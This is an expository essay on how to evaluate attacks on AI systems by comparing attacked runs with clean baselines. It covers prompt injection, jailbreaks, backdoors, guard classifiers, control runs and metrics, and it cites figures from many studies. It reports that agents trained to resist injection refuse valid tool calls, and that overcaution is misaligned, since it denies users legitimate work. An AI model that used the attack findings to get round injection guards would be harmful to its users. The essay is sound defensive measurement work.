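# Separating Adversarial Harm from Baseline Failure When Evaluating AI Systems

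## Failures with and without an attacker

Adversarial testing measures how an AI system behaves when somebody is trying to make it fail. A tester hides misleading text in a document that the system will read, or rewords a forbidden request until the system complies, and counts how often this works. But AI systems also leave facts out of summaries and answer questions wrongly when nobody interferes with them, so a count of failures during an attack can include failures that would have happened anyway. To separate these from the failures the attack caused, an evaluator needs to know how the same system does on the same tasks without the attack.

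Research on attacks mostly leaves ordinary failure to other fields. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that design flaws cause failures such as inaccuracy outside adversarial use, and put those flaws out of scope. That boundary is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but it is less help to someone investigating a bad output, because the output does not show what caused it.

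The difficulty grows in a pipeline, a system in which each stage, such as retrieval, summarisation or action, works on the output of the one before. Some stages are lossy, meaning that they can drop or distort information in ordinary use. A summariser is lossy almost by definition, since a short text cannot hold everything in a long one. Similarly, an agent that shortens its own history can lose a user's instruction. If a summariser drops the payment deadline from a contract, the stage that pays the bill may pay late without making any error of its own. An attacker could cause the same late payment by planting text in the contract.

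Inspecting an output closely does not reliably show whether an attacker was involved. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, had groups of language-model agents judge claims and write out their reasons. They represented the texts numerically, placing those with similar meanings close together, and measured each text's distance from the centre of the honest group. Honest texts lay at a median distance of 0.53 radians, and a tenth of them lay beyond 0.99. Malicious texts, which kept the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning, had medians between 0.58 and 0.85. Honest agents differed from one another more than the attacks differed from them, so no cut-off on distance could separate the two. A simpler check on wording did considerably better, and a stricter output format reduced the variation among honest texts, so the result concerns free text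 and one kind of check.

### Clean runs and attacked runs

A clean run is a run of the system on a task with no attack present. An attacked run uses the same system and task with the attack present. The baseline failure rate, p0, is the share of clean runs that fail. The attacked failure rate, p1, is the share of attacked runs that fail by the same definition of failure. The excess failure rate is the difference, p1 − p0.

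*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that reach an agent through its add-on instructions, or "skills", includes a clean baseline built for this purpose. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fully completed 50.0% of its tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. The failure rate therefore rose from 50.0% (p0) to 68.3% (p1), an excess of 18.3 points. Attributing every failure under attack to the attacker would overstate the damage almost fourfold. These figures are rough because the clean rate comes from 47 separate runs, reweighted to match 60 attacked cases.

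Most published work reports a different number, the attack success rate (ASR). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that studies usually compute it as the share of attack goals that testers achieve. This differs from the share of attacks that succeed, which the name suggests, when testers can try more than once per goal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe the common version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. For each goal, the tester collects responses up to a limit, called the attempt budget, and the goal counts as achieved if any response passes. A judge decides whether a response passes, and the judge may be a person, a rule such as a list of refusal phrases, or another model. Whether the rate counts attacks or goals, it uses only attacked runs, so it doesn't measure what the system would have done without an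 attack.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

How much that omission matters depends on the attacker's goal. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attack a model that reads a text and picks one of several named options, and they distinguish two goals. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one specific wrong option. The distinction also applies to other systems, where an untargeted attack aims for any failure of the task and a targeted attack aims for a chosen outcome.

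The success rate of an untargeted attack should be compared with the baseline failure rate, because ordinary failures also count as successes for the attacker. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested tool-using agents on chores such as handling email and paying bills, with instructions planted in the material the agents read along the way, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Its "untargeted attack success rate" is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does not properly solve the user's task. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, failed 31% of the time with no attack present. With three weak injection wordings, the untargeted success rates were 31.5%, 32.8% and 33.2%, between half a point and a little over two points above the baseline and well inside the margin of error. With a fourth, stronger wording, the rate was 49.9%, about 19 points above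 the baseline.

Baseline failures also distort comparisons between models. Under that stronger attack, Command-R+ failed 74.9% of the time, which makes it look far more vulnerable than GPT-4o. But it failed 74.6% of the time without any attack, so the attack raised its failure rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. Readers can work this out from the paper because Debenedetti and colleagues report the clean rates beside the attacked ones, but not if they see only the untargeted rate in someone else's abstract.

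For a targeted attack, the evaluator needs to know how often the attacker's chosen outcome occurs without an attack, rather than how often the task fails. If the outcome is unusual enough, it almost never occurs without one. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured injections against two undefended models and found success rates of 41% and 43%, with clean rates near zero, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the successes.

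Some outcomes that an attacker wants are also common without an attack. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) tried to steer a quiz-answering agent towards option C by showing it earlier examples in which C was correct. On cybersecurity questions, an agent running on GPT-5.4 Mini chose C 20.69% of the time both before and after the attack. A tester who ran only the attacked condition would have credited the attack with success on about one question in five. The same agent had answered 98% of those questions correctly, so nearly all of its C answers were right. With a weaker model, Phi3-14B, and a second attack that pushed back on the agent's first answer, the rate rose from 13.79% to 25.86%, and that 12-point increase is the figure worth reporting.

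The same thing happens whenever the attacker's goal is an item on a short list. *A Finger on the Scale* (2026) describes attacks that nudge an agent towards one sports brand or Python package among a handful of candidates. The agent might choose any of them on its merits, so the study reports how often it picks the target without the attack, how often it does so with the attack, and the difference. The study also cautions that the rate can rise less for an item the agent already favours. Single cases can mislead as well. In *Decision Hijacking* (2026), one of five successful attacks in a group promoted an option that the model had already picked in all five baseline calls.

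Jailbreaks, which aim to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, follow this pattern if compliance is the chosen outcome. The baseline is then how often the model complies when a user simply asks. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to several models in plain form. According to their model-based judge, Vicuna-7B complied with 24% of them and Llama 2-7B with none. With one attack, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, the rates were 34% for Vicuna and 18% for Llama 2. The attack therefore added 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 18 on Llama 2, even though its raw success rate was nearly twice as high on Vicuna. With 50 requests, those gains amount to five and nine extra successes, so a second test could easily reverse their order.

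An attacker can also get the chosen outcome while the agent completes the user's task. This happened in 48.1% of successful attacks in one of the two settings that *SkillHarm* (2026) covers, and in 8 of 23 successful attacks in *SkillSafetyBench*. Counting failed tasks would miss all of these runs, so a targeted attack needs its own check and its own clean rate.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a summariser 100 documents, each containing one decisive fact that the summary must keep. The summariser runs once on each clean document and once on the same document with an attacker's text inserted. The attack is untargeted, and a run fails if the summary omits the fact. The summariser fails in 30 clean runs and 34 attacked runs. Because every document appears in both conditions, the evaluator can pair the results.

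| | Attacked run keeps the fact | Attacked run omits the fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean run keeps the fact** | 60 (pass both times) | 10 (harmed) | 70 |
| **Clean run omits the fact** | 6 (rescued) | 24 (fail both times) | 30 |
| **Total** | 66 | 34 | 100 |

A harmed case passes in the clean run and fails in the attacked run. A rescued case does the reverse.

The same 200 summaries yield three correct headline figures. Counting every omission in an attacked run gives "34% attack success". Subtracting the 30% baseline gives "4 points of excess failure". Counting only the documents that fail with the attack but not without it gives "10 harmed cases". The 24 documents that fail both times cancel in the subtraction: (24 + 10) − (24 + 6) = 10 − 6 = 4. The excess is therefore the number of harmed documents minus the number rescued (those that fail only without the attack), and it can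 be small even when many documents change outcome.

An attacker has no obvious reason to help, so the most likely explanation for the six rescued cases is chance. Many summarisers choose their words partly at random and give a different summary each time they run. If chance can turn six failures into passes, it can also turn some passes into failures, so a few of the 10 harmed cases may have nothing to do with the attack. A case is counted as harmed if it passed without the attack and failed with it, whatever the cause. Without pairing the runs, the evaluator would know even less, because totals of 30 and 34 failures are consistent with any number of harmed cases from 4 to 34.

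Khan and P's method would give a fourth number, 10 out of 70, or 14%. They score an attack only on items that the model gets right without it, so the failure rate before the attack is zero. This suits their model, which computes its answer in a single pass and writes no text. But a summariser that varies from run to run would fail on some of those 70 documents in a second clean run too.

### What wrong attribution costs

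Suppose the team that owns the summariser sees only the 34% failure rate and buys a filter against malicious text. Even a perfect filter would lower the rate by only 4 points, because the summariser loses the decisive fact in 30 documents out of 100 even without an attack. To reduce those failures, the team needed to repair the summariser itself.

Training agents to resist attacks may even raise their baseline failure rate. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested three defences that train agents to resist injected instructions, using open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The trained agents refused valid tool calls before they had seen any threat, and early failures led to repeated retries, with timeout rates reaching 99%. These models are small by current standards, and the damage may be milder in larger ones, but it affects every user, attacked or not.

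The opposite mistake is to treat a real attack as ordinary error. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose reports keep breaking a privacy rule. The company blames the model and retrains it. The violations stop but return a reporting cycle later, because nobody removed the planted document in the system's shared memory that caused them. The researchers then ran an automated attribution method on 64 failures caused by such documents, and it attributed all 64 to the model. Since every failure in that set came from an attack, the test doesn't measure how the method would perform on a mixture of attacks and ordinary errors, but a method that missed every attack is no use for detecting them. The same mistake is possible with the invented summariser. A manager may dismiss the difference between 30 and 34 as ordinary error, when it could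 include an attack that reliably removes the fact from a few important contracts.

### What the evaluator must answer

Failure rates with and without an attack should be measured under comparable conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with clinical trials, where nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The summariser's evaluator can make a similar mistake. Inserting an attack makes a document longer, and the summary of a longer document may omit more facts whoever wrote the extra text, so a clean run on the shorter original is not obviously the right baseline.

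The same table gives 34%, 4 points, 10 cases or 14%, depending on the measure. A buyer of defences will care about a different measure from an investigator looking for victims.

Sixteen documents changed their result between the two conditions, ten for the worse and six for the better. A fair coin tossed sixteen times splits at least that unevenly about 45% of the time, so these data are consistent with the attack having no effect.

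If the summariser is part of a pipeline, the evaluator also needs to identify which stage failed. The retrieval stage may have fetched the wrong page, the summariser may have dropped the fact, or the final stage may have failed to use a fact that the summary kept. The attacker's text could have entered at any of these stages and caused harm at a later one.

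## Choosing the run without the attack

The evaluator can estimate how much of the attack's apparent effect in the invented test came from added length alone by running the summariser a third time, with a harmless paragraph of the same length in place of the attack. If 33 of these summaries omitted the decisive fact, extra length would account for three of the four points of excess failure, and the attacker's wording for one. Differences this small could be due to chance with 100 documents, but the same subtraction works on larger samples.

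A run "without the attack" can take several forms. Each leaves out a different part of what the attacker did, so comparing it with the attacked run isolates a different cause.

| Comparison run | Held fixed | What changes | What the difference measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack text removed | System, task, rest of the input | The attack text goes and the input gets shorter | The whole effect of adding the text | It mixes malicious content with added length |
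| Inert text in its place | System, task, length, position | Harmless words replace malicious ones | The effect of the malicious content | The harmless text may do harm of its own |
| Random change of the same size | System, task, size and place of the change | Random content replaces the attacker's design | The effect of that design | Testers may match the wrong kind of size, or keep only the worst random sample |
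| Backdoor trigger shown to a model without the backdoor | Test inputs, trigger, type of model | The training data contain no poisoned examples | The effect of the planted backdoor | A small difference can hide inputs that fool both models |
| Lossy stage bypassed | Task, input, later stages | Later stages receive the full material | Failures that depend on the lossy stage | The longer material, or the attack's original wording, may affect later stages |
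| Attacker's goal as an ordinary request | System, tools, goal | The user asks for the goal openly | How far the attack falls short of what the system can do | The system may refuse an open request that it could carry out |

### Removing the attack text or replacing it

Removing the attack is simple when the evaluator planted it and still has the original document. LLMail-Inject, a dataset made up entirely of attack emails, has no originals. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore uses GPT-4o-mini to delete the injected text from each email, with instructions to return only the legitimate prose and not to pad or invent anything. The paper accepts an empty result if nothing legitimate remains. The paired emails differ in length as well as content, so a detector could look accurate on them by treating longer emails as attacks.

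An inert-text control avoids this by putting harmless text of similar length where the attack would go. *CLASP* (2026), a study of a detector for poisoned text, reused one random seed so that each harmless string landed at the same character position in the same file as its malicious counterpart.

Evaluators also have to decide what kind of harmless text to use. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven guards, small classifiers that screen documents for injected instructions before the main model reads them. They planted attacks in legal contracts and, for comparison, added two harmless inserts: irrelevant boilerplate of matching length, and a harmless instruction addressed to a machine. One guard, built by Horizon Labs specifically for attacks inside documents, recognised two of the five attacks in legal wording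 when it saw them alone. It flagged 54% of the contracts that contained either of those two attacks, but it also flagged 38% of the same contracts with a harmless insert, so most of the apparent detection was a reaction to the contract having been edited. The guard flagged 99% of contracts with attacks in blunter language, and the reaction to editing explains much less of that result.

A harmless instruction can show whether a guard flags any text that instructs a machine, which boilerplate cannot. When Heimann and colleagues used general language models as guards, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 80% of the contracts containing the harmless instruction, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none. Haiku was reacting to the presence of an instruction to a machine, whatever it asked for.

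Running the removal and inert-text controls together separates the effect of the attack's wording from the effect of having any text present. *Extended to Reality* (2026), which describes attacks that place objects bearing text in 3D scenes, tested whether the wording swayed the model that rated each scene's plausibility. It compared injected text, neutral text of the same length and no text over 150 images. Injected text scored higher than no text, but the scores for injected and neutral text differed by only 2.69 on average, so the rater was mostly responding to the presence of an object with writing on it.

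### Harmless text that does harm

Inert text is a fair control only if it doesn't affect performance itself, and researchers disagree about how often that is true. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested the effect of putting whitespace between a piece of evidence and the question about it. It then tested masking, which hides the filler from the model but leaves the evidence just as far from the question. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens (words or pieces of words), and the paper concluded that length hurts performance even without distraction.

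In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested the claim on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time, but only 48% to 54% of the time when the same filler was masked. Liu attributes the drop to masking creating long gaps between positions, which do not occur in training.

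The choice of filler also mattered on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The same model scored 59.1% with no filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% if the filler was neutral, 53.9% if it was masked and 36.0% if it was whitespace. The apparent effect of the same added length therefore ranged from a drop of under 2 points to a drop of 23. An evaluator who assumed whitespace was inert would subtract far too much and understate the attack's harm. These are small models, though, and filler that has no effect when a model looks up a code may still hurt when it writes a summary. Liu also cites earlier work in which a single irrelevant sentence degraded reasoning.

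Off-topic text can also supply wrong answers. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), which involves no attacker, a model solves a problem either from scratch or after reading several candidate solutions. When the model was given long solutions to unrelated problems as a placebo, its accuracy fell 16.4 points below solving from scratch. With solutions to the right problem, accuracy was only 4.5 points higher than with the placebo, and the interval around that difference included zero. Without the placebo, readers would have attributed the loss to the candidates' content, even though unrelated text reproduces it. But the model also seems to have copied answers from the placebo, since 104 of its 192 wrong answers in that condition matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

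It is hard to tell what a distraction attack does without an inert arm, which here means a run with the distraction but no malicious instruction. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated puzzles in prompts, each with a malicious instruction attached. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on a re-annotated subset of MMLU fell from 84.0% to between 12.8% and under 1%, depending on the puzzle. The researchers attribute such damage mainly to the extra reasoning that a puzzle provokes, but the same model scored only 1.56% when malicious instructions were injected without a puzzle. The puzzle made more difference on a test of following instructions, where DeepSeek-Llama-8B scored 56.4% normally, 53.3% with injected instructions alone and 10.2% when coding puzzles were added. The main results include no run with the puzzle alone, so we can't tell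 from them how much of the damage comes from distraction and how much from obeying the malicious instruction.

### Random changes of the same size

For images, the natural control is a random pattern that covers the same pixels. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked two models that steer a simulated robot from camera images. The attack covered a small square of each image with a computed pattern, and the control filled the same square with random content. The table gives the share of tasks that the robot completed.

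| Model and task set | Clean | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Long | 91.0% | 80.0% | 9.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 94.0% | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 54.2% | 24.2% | 0.8% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, blocking part of the view accounts for 11 of the 82 points lost on the first task set and none of the loss on the second. For the base OpenVLA model, it accounts for 30 of the 53 points lost. Someone who tested only the base model, and only with and without the attack, would credit the computed pattern with 30 points of damage that a random patch also causes. The computed pattern added only 23 points, but little more was possible, because random patches alone had cut success to 24.2%.

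A computed pattern may cause larger errors in the robot's movements than a control patch covering the same number of pixels, and large errors of any kind might be hard to recover from. To test whether error size explains the lasting damage, Wu and colleagues removed the patch partway through and counted how often the robot still finished. In the control runs, they added random errors to the robot's movements, matching the size of the attack's errors at each step. After about two seconds of disturbance on LIBERO-Long, the robot recovered in 36.2% of attacked episodes and 89.9% of those with random errors. When the random errors all pushed in one direction, it recovered in 87.0%. The size of the errors therefore explains little of the lasting damage.

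Text has no obvious unit of size, but testers can use the same number of words in the comparison run as in the attack. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) reports attacks on text classifiers using three-word triggers. Across six datasets, randomly chosen words had success rates of 4% to 21%, while optimised words had rates of 19% to 36%. On the HATE dataset, random words achieved 21.0% and optimised words 35.5%, so more than half of the attack's success rate could be reached without optimising the words. On a news dataset, the figures were 4.0% and 23.0%. The margins around these averages are wide.

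A random control loses its purpose if testers keep only the most damaging sample. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that "random" triggers cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 11%, almost as low as the 8.6% that an established attack achieved. But the researchers sampled many words and selected among them by how badly the model did, and the winning trigger was "pointless sooooo lifeless". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) treats the same procedure as a simple attack, and reports that it cut accuracy to as little as 0% on one class of a sentence-reasoning task. A control is fair if testers draw its random words without looking at the results, or give the random search and the attack the same number of attempts.

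### Showing the trigger to a clean model

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. The right control gives the same triggered input to a model trained without those examples. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with and without the poisoned examples and tested both on the same triggered texts.

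When an attacker rewrote hate-speech test items as poetry, a classifier poisoned to respond to that style gave the attacker's answer 90.04% of the time, and a classifier with no backdoor gave it 88.55% of the time. Another attack used sentence structure as the trigger. On a dataset of offensive language, the poisoned classifier gave the attacker's answer 99.19% of the time, and the one with no backdoor gave it 3.76% of the time. The two attacks have similar raw success rates, but the backdoor adds 1.5 percentage points in the first case and 95 in the second. Shen and colleagues call this increase the attack success rate difference.

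The poetry still fools the classifier, so the attack is harmful even if the gap is small. But a small gap does mean that checking the training data for poison would give little protection, because the rewriting works without poisoned data.

### Bypassing a stage and asking openly

If the invented summariser feeds a stage that pays bills, the evaluator can bypass the summariser and give the payment stage the whole contract. Testing clean and attacked contracts with and without the summariser gives four failure rates. If the attack raises the failure rate by 4 percentage points with the summariser and not at all without it, the attack does its damage through the summary. If the increase is 4 points either way, repairing the summariser won't stop the attack. The comparison is imperfect because the whole contract is longer and still contains the attacker's exact words, which a summary might have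 dropped.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a similar comparison with no attacker. In a benchmark called ChainSWE, coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the testers reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier attempts, including any errors. An evaluator who ignored those inherited errors could easily blame an attacker for failures late in the series.

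The last control in the list covers attacks that fail because the system couldn't have done what the attacker wanted. *RAISED* (2026) assumes that the agent always has the tool the attack needs, so no attack fails because the tool is missing. It also warns that an agent that stops early will look safe. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) checks that the agent actually retrieved the attack text, and counts agents that tried the attacker's goal and failed separately from those that ignored or refused it. Giving the agent the goal as an ordinary request tests its ability more directly. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time when a user asks and 30% when an attacker plants the instruction, the low attack success rate reflects limited skill more than resistance. But an agent may refuse a harmful request from its user, so the test may need a harmless goal of similar difficulty (the section on tool-using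 agents covers such measures).

For jailbreaks, the plain request is already the baseline, so it needs no separate run.

### Attacks that change the right answer

Comparing two runs assumes that the same answer is correct in both, but an attacker's edit can make a different answer correct. If a supplier inserts a clause into a contract that moves the payment deadline, a summary that gives the new date is accurate, and scoring it against the original contract would wrongly count it as a failure. One of the triggers in Arockiaraj and colleagues' study is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a person who read those words in front of a glowing review might also call the whole text negative.

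The same problem affects the most striking result in Liu's study. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when statements in the same format as the evidence replaced the neutral filler. But some of those statements gave the river a different code, and nothing marked which code was correct. The longest contexts contained about 50 of these conflicting statements on average, so a careful human could only have guessed. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens with no conflicting code, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, so statements that merely resembled the evidence did little harm there. Most of the drop came from questions that no longer had a single right answer.

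To guard against this, evaluators can review each edited input before counting it. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on models that return a decision, such as one option from a list, instead of text. Language-model reviewers checked whether the original answer was still correct after each edit and kept 5,586 of 7,802 edits. One attack method adds options that are meant to be wrong but closely resemble the right one. Many of the added options were also right, and the reviewers kept only 67 of the method's 357 edits. Its success rate was 8.3% after the review and would have been 38.4% without it.

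The review rechecked only edits that had fooled at least one model, so it was stricter with successful attacks than with unsuccessful ones. An edit that changed the correct answer but fooled no model could still count as a failed attack, which would lower the success rate.

### Attackers who choose weak inputs

Attackers don't have to use typical inputs. Suppose 25 of the 100 invented contracts have long appendices, and the summariser omits the decisive fact from these 75% of the time, against 15% for the other 75 contracts. The average clean failure rate is still 30%. If an attacker targets only the contracts with appendices, 78% of the summaries might fail. That is 48 percentage points above the average clean rate, but the attack adds only 3 points to the failure rate the evaluator gets by running the same 25 contracts clean.

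In tests on real contracts, Heimann and colleagues compared each attacked contract with its own original, because a guard's score after the attack depended heavily on its score before it. Two of their guards flagged every untouched contract in a public collection of 510, so they would have appeared to catch any attack planted there.

Choosing inputs by their results can also bias the comparison. If the evaluator keeps only the contracts on which an attack has just succeeded, some of those successes will have been luck, and a new clean run will look better even if the attack did nothing. The evaluator should therefore fix the selection first and then run both conditions again. After Hu and colleagues finished searching for effective edits, they sent each original question and its edited version three more times. They counted a success only if at least two of the original answers were right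 and at least two of the edited ones were wrong. Individual clean answers were wrong 0.17% of the time, while the attacks overturned 46.3% of correct decisions, so existing weakness on those questions explains almost none of the effect.

An attacker can do harm without adding any text, by finding the contracts a system handles worst and submitting only those. Comparing attacked and clean runs on the same inputs leaves this harm out, so it should be reported separately, as the clean failure rate on the chosen inputs minus the average clean failure rate. In the invented case, choosing the inputs adds 75 − 30 = 45 points and the attack text adds another 3. The effect of searching for effective edits can also be measured. On a sample of Hu and colleagues' questions, the first edit proposed overturned 13.1% of correct decisions, and the full search overturned 43.2%.

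A filter for malicious text would not reduce the 45 points. Whether to count them in a risk estimate depends on who supplies the documents. A company that reviews contracts drafted by the other side should include them, since the other side can add as many appendices as it likes. If the company only summarises its own archive, it should expect the ordinary 30% rate, because no attacker chooses the contracts.

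## Measures that compare attacked and clean performance

A fair comparison gives the evaluator a clean failure rate, p0, and an attacked failure rate, p1. Most robustness research counts successes instead of failures, so clean accuracy is 1 − p0 and accuracy under attack is 1 − p1. Four measures are commonly used to compare the two rates. The last column of the table gives their values for the invented summariser, which kept the decisive fact in 70 of 100 clean runs and 66 of 100 attacked runs.

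| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 1 − p1 | How often does the system succeed during an attack? | 66% |
| Absolute drop | p1 − p0 | How many more tasks in every 100 fail? | 4 points |
| Relative drop | (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) | What share of its clean successes does the system lose, on balance? | 5.7% |
| Conditional attack success | harmed cases / cases that pass clean | How often does a task that passes clean fail under attack? | 14.3% |

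The absolute drop is another name for the excess failure rate. The relative drop, which many papers call the performance drop rate, is the absolute drop divided by clean accuracy. A reader can calculate both from the clean and attacked failure rates alone. Conditional attack success needs paired results because it counts the 10 harmed documents and ignores the 6 rescued ones. The relative drop subtracts the rescued documents from the harmed ones, (10 − 6)/70, so it can never exceed conditional attack success on the same cases.

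Many attack papers skip examples that the model already gets wrong, which makes the attack success rate equal to the relative drop in accuracy. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that runs published attacks on language models and follows this convention. In an example from the library's documentation page, *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a classifier labelled 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, and an attack overturned 128 of those 157. The attack success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%, and accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%. The relative drop, (78.5 − 14.5)/78.5, is also 81.5%. The two figures match because the attack leaves the 43 misclassified reviews unchanged, so they count as failures both before and after it.

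Hu and colleagues also attack only correct decisions, and the relative drop they report is smaller when clean and attacked accuracy are measured on different questions. Jev, the commercial decision model they attacked, had a clean accuracy of 92.9% over all 862 questions and an accuracy under attack of 53.8% over only the questions it had first answered correctly. From these two rates, they report a relative drop of 42.1%. On matched questions, where 99.3% of the clean answers were right, they report a drop of 45.7%, close to their reported conditional attack success of 46.3%.

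A measure's name doesn't reliably indicate its formula. *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines "Drop Rate" as an absolute drop, the fall in correct answers divided by the number of questions. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, the drop rate is 15% by that formula and 25% by the one Hu and colleagues use.

### Three systems and three winners

Suppose an evaluator runs three hypothetical systems on the same 100 tasks, with and without an attack.

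| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Possible conditional attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | **60%** | 30 points | 33% | 33% to 44% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 15 points | **25%** | 25% to 92% |
| C | 40% | 28% | **12 points** | 30% | 30% to 100% |

A has the highest accuracy under attack, B the smallest relative drop and C the smallest absolute drop. Clean and attacked accuracy alone don't determine conditional attack success. It equals the relative drop if the attack rescues no tasks. If the two accuracies stay the same, each rescued task means one more harmed task, so conditional attack success rises.

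Someone choosing a system to deploy needs to know both its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. If a share q of tasks come under attack, expected accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack. A is higher on both rates, so its expected accuracy is highest for any q, even though B and C have smaller drops. A fourth system that fell from 80% to 65% would have higher expected accuracy than A only if more than two thirds of tasks came under attack.

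The absolute drop is useful for decisions about defences. A perfect defence with no side effects would recover 30 of every 100 attacked tasks on A and 12 on C. If the systems face the same number of attacked tasks, the defence should go to A first, even though A is the best system to deploy.

Researchers comparing an attack's effect on easy and hard tasks may prefer the relative drop, since losing 12 points matters more to a system that starts at 40% than to one that starts at 90%. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how far bad advice from users misleads AI agents and models on six benchmarks, where clean scores range from 44% to 91%. But the ranking depends on counting successes rather than failures. A's failure rate quadruples, from 10% to 40%, while C's grows by only a fifth, from 60% to 72%.

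Conditional attack success is most useful to people who give a system only the work it usually does well, because it measures how likely an attacker is to spoil a task that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Natural error and boundary error

Research on image classifiers built baseline correction into its measures early. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, consider an attacker who can move an input x by a distance of at most ε. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong as they stand. Robust error is the share for which the classifier gives a wrong answer at x or at some point within ε of it. Boundary error is the share that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. These satisfy

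robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The equation is exact. The attacker may leave x unchanged, so every input that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards robust error, and these inputs make up the natural error. The rest of the robust error consists of inputs that the classifier gets right at x but wrong at some point within ε of x. Scoring uses the correct label for x at every point, so if the classifier is right at x, it is wrong at a nearby point exactly when its answer there differs from its answer at x. Such a point exists exactly when x lies within ε of the boundary. No input belongs to both groups, so their shares add up to the robust error.

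Natural error corresponds to p0, robust error to p1 and boundary error to the excess failure rate. There are no rescued cases, because the definition assumes an attacker who always makes the most damaging choice, including doing nothing. An ordinary test can have rescued cases. The summariser's attacker inserts text into every document, so the sum has a third term for the rescued cases: 34 = 30 + 10 − 6. Testers also can't usually try every point within ε, so the failure rate they measure may understate robust error.

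Zhang and colleagues illustrate the split with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose correct label switches between negative and positive every ε. A classifier that gets every label right has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a stretch with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time but has no boundary error, because it has no boundary. Its robust error is 50%, compared with 100% for the perfect classifier. The example shows that a classifier with no boundary error can still be useless, but comparing the two robust errors is unfair to the perfect classifier, because moving an input by ε can change its correct label.

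The split led to TRADES, a training method that penalises natural error and instability separately and lets the developer choose the balance. Against attacks with full access to the model, it reached about 57% accuracy, while the earlier defences that Zhang and colleagues cite reached at most about 47%. Its instability penalty only approximates boundary error. As *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, the penalty pulls the answers to clean and attacked inputs together even when the clean answer is wrong, so it can also make wrong answers more stable.

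Newer papers study how much clean accuracy a robust classifier must lose, which requires separate figures for clean and attacked performance. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that training with weaker perturbations only for inputs near the decision boundary improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that, with a flexible enough family of classifiers, the loss in "geometric accuracy" is at most of order √ε, so it shrinks towards zero as the allowed perturbation size ε does.

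### Subtracting clean error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on damage that no attacker designed, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For each kind, the corruption error is the classifier's total error over the five levels divided by the total for AlexNet, an older classifier that serves as a yardstick. The relative corruption error subtracts clean error first:

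relative corruption error = sum over levels of (classifier's error − its clean error) / sum over levels of (AlexNet's error − its clean error).

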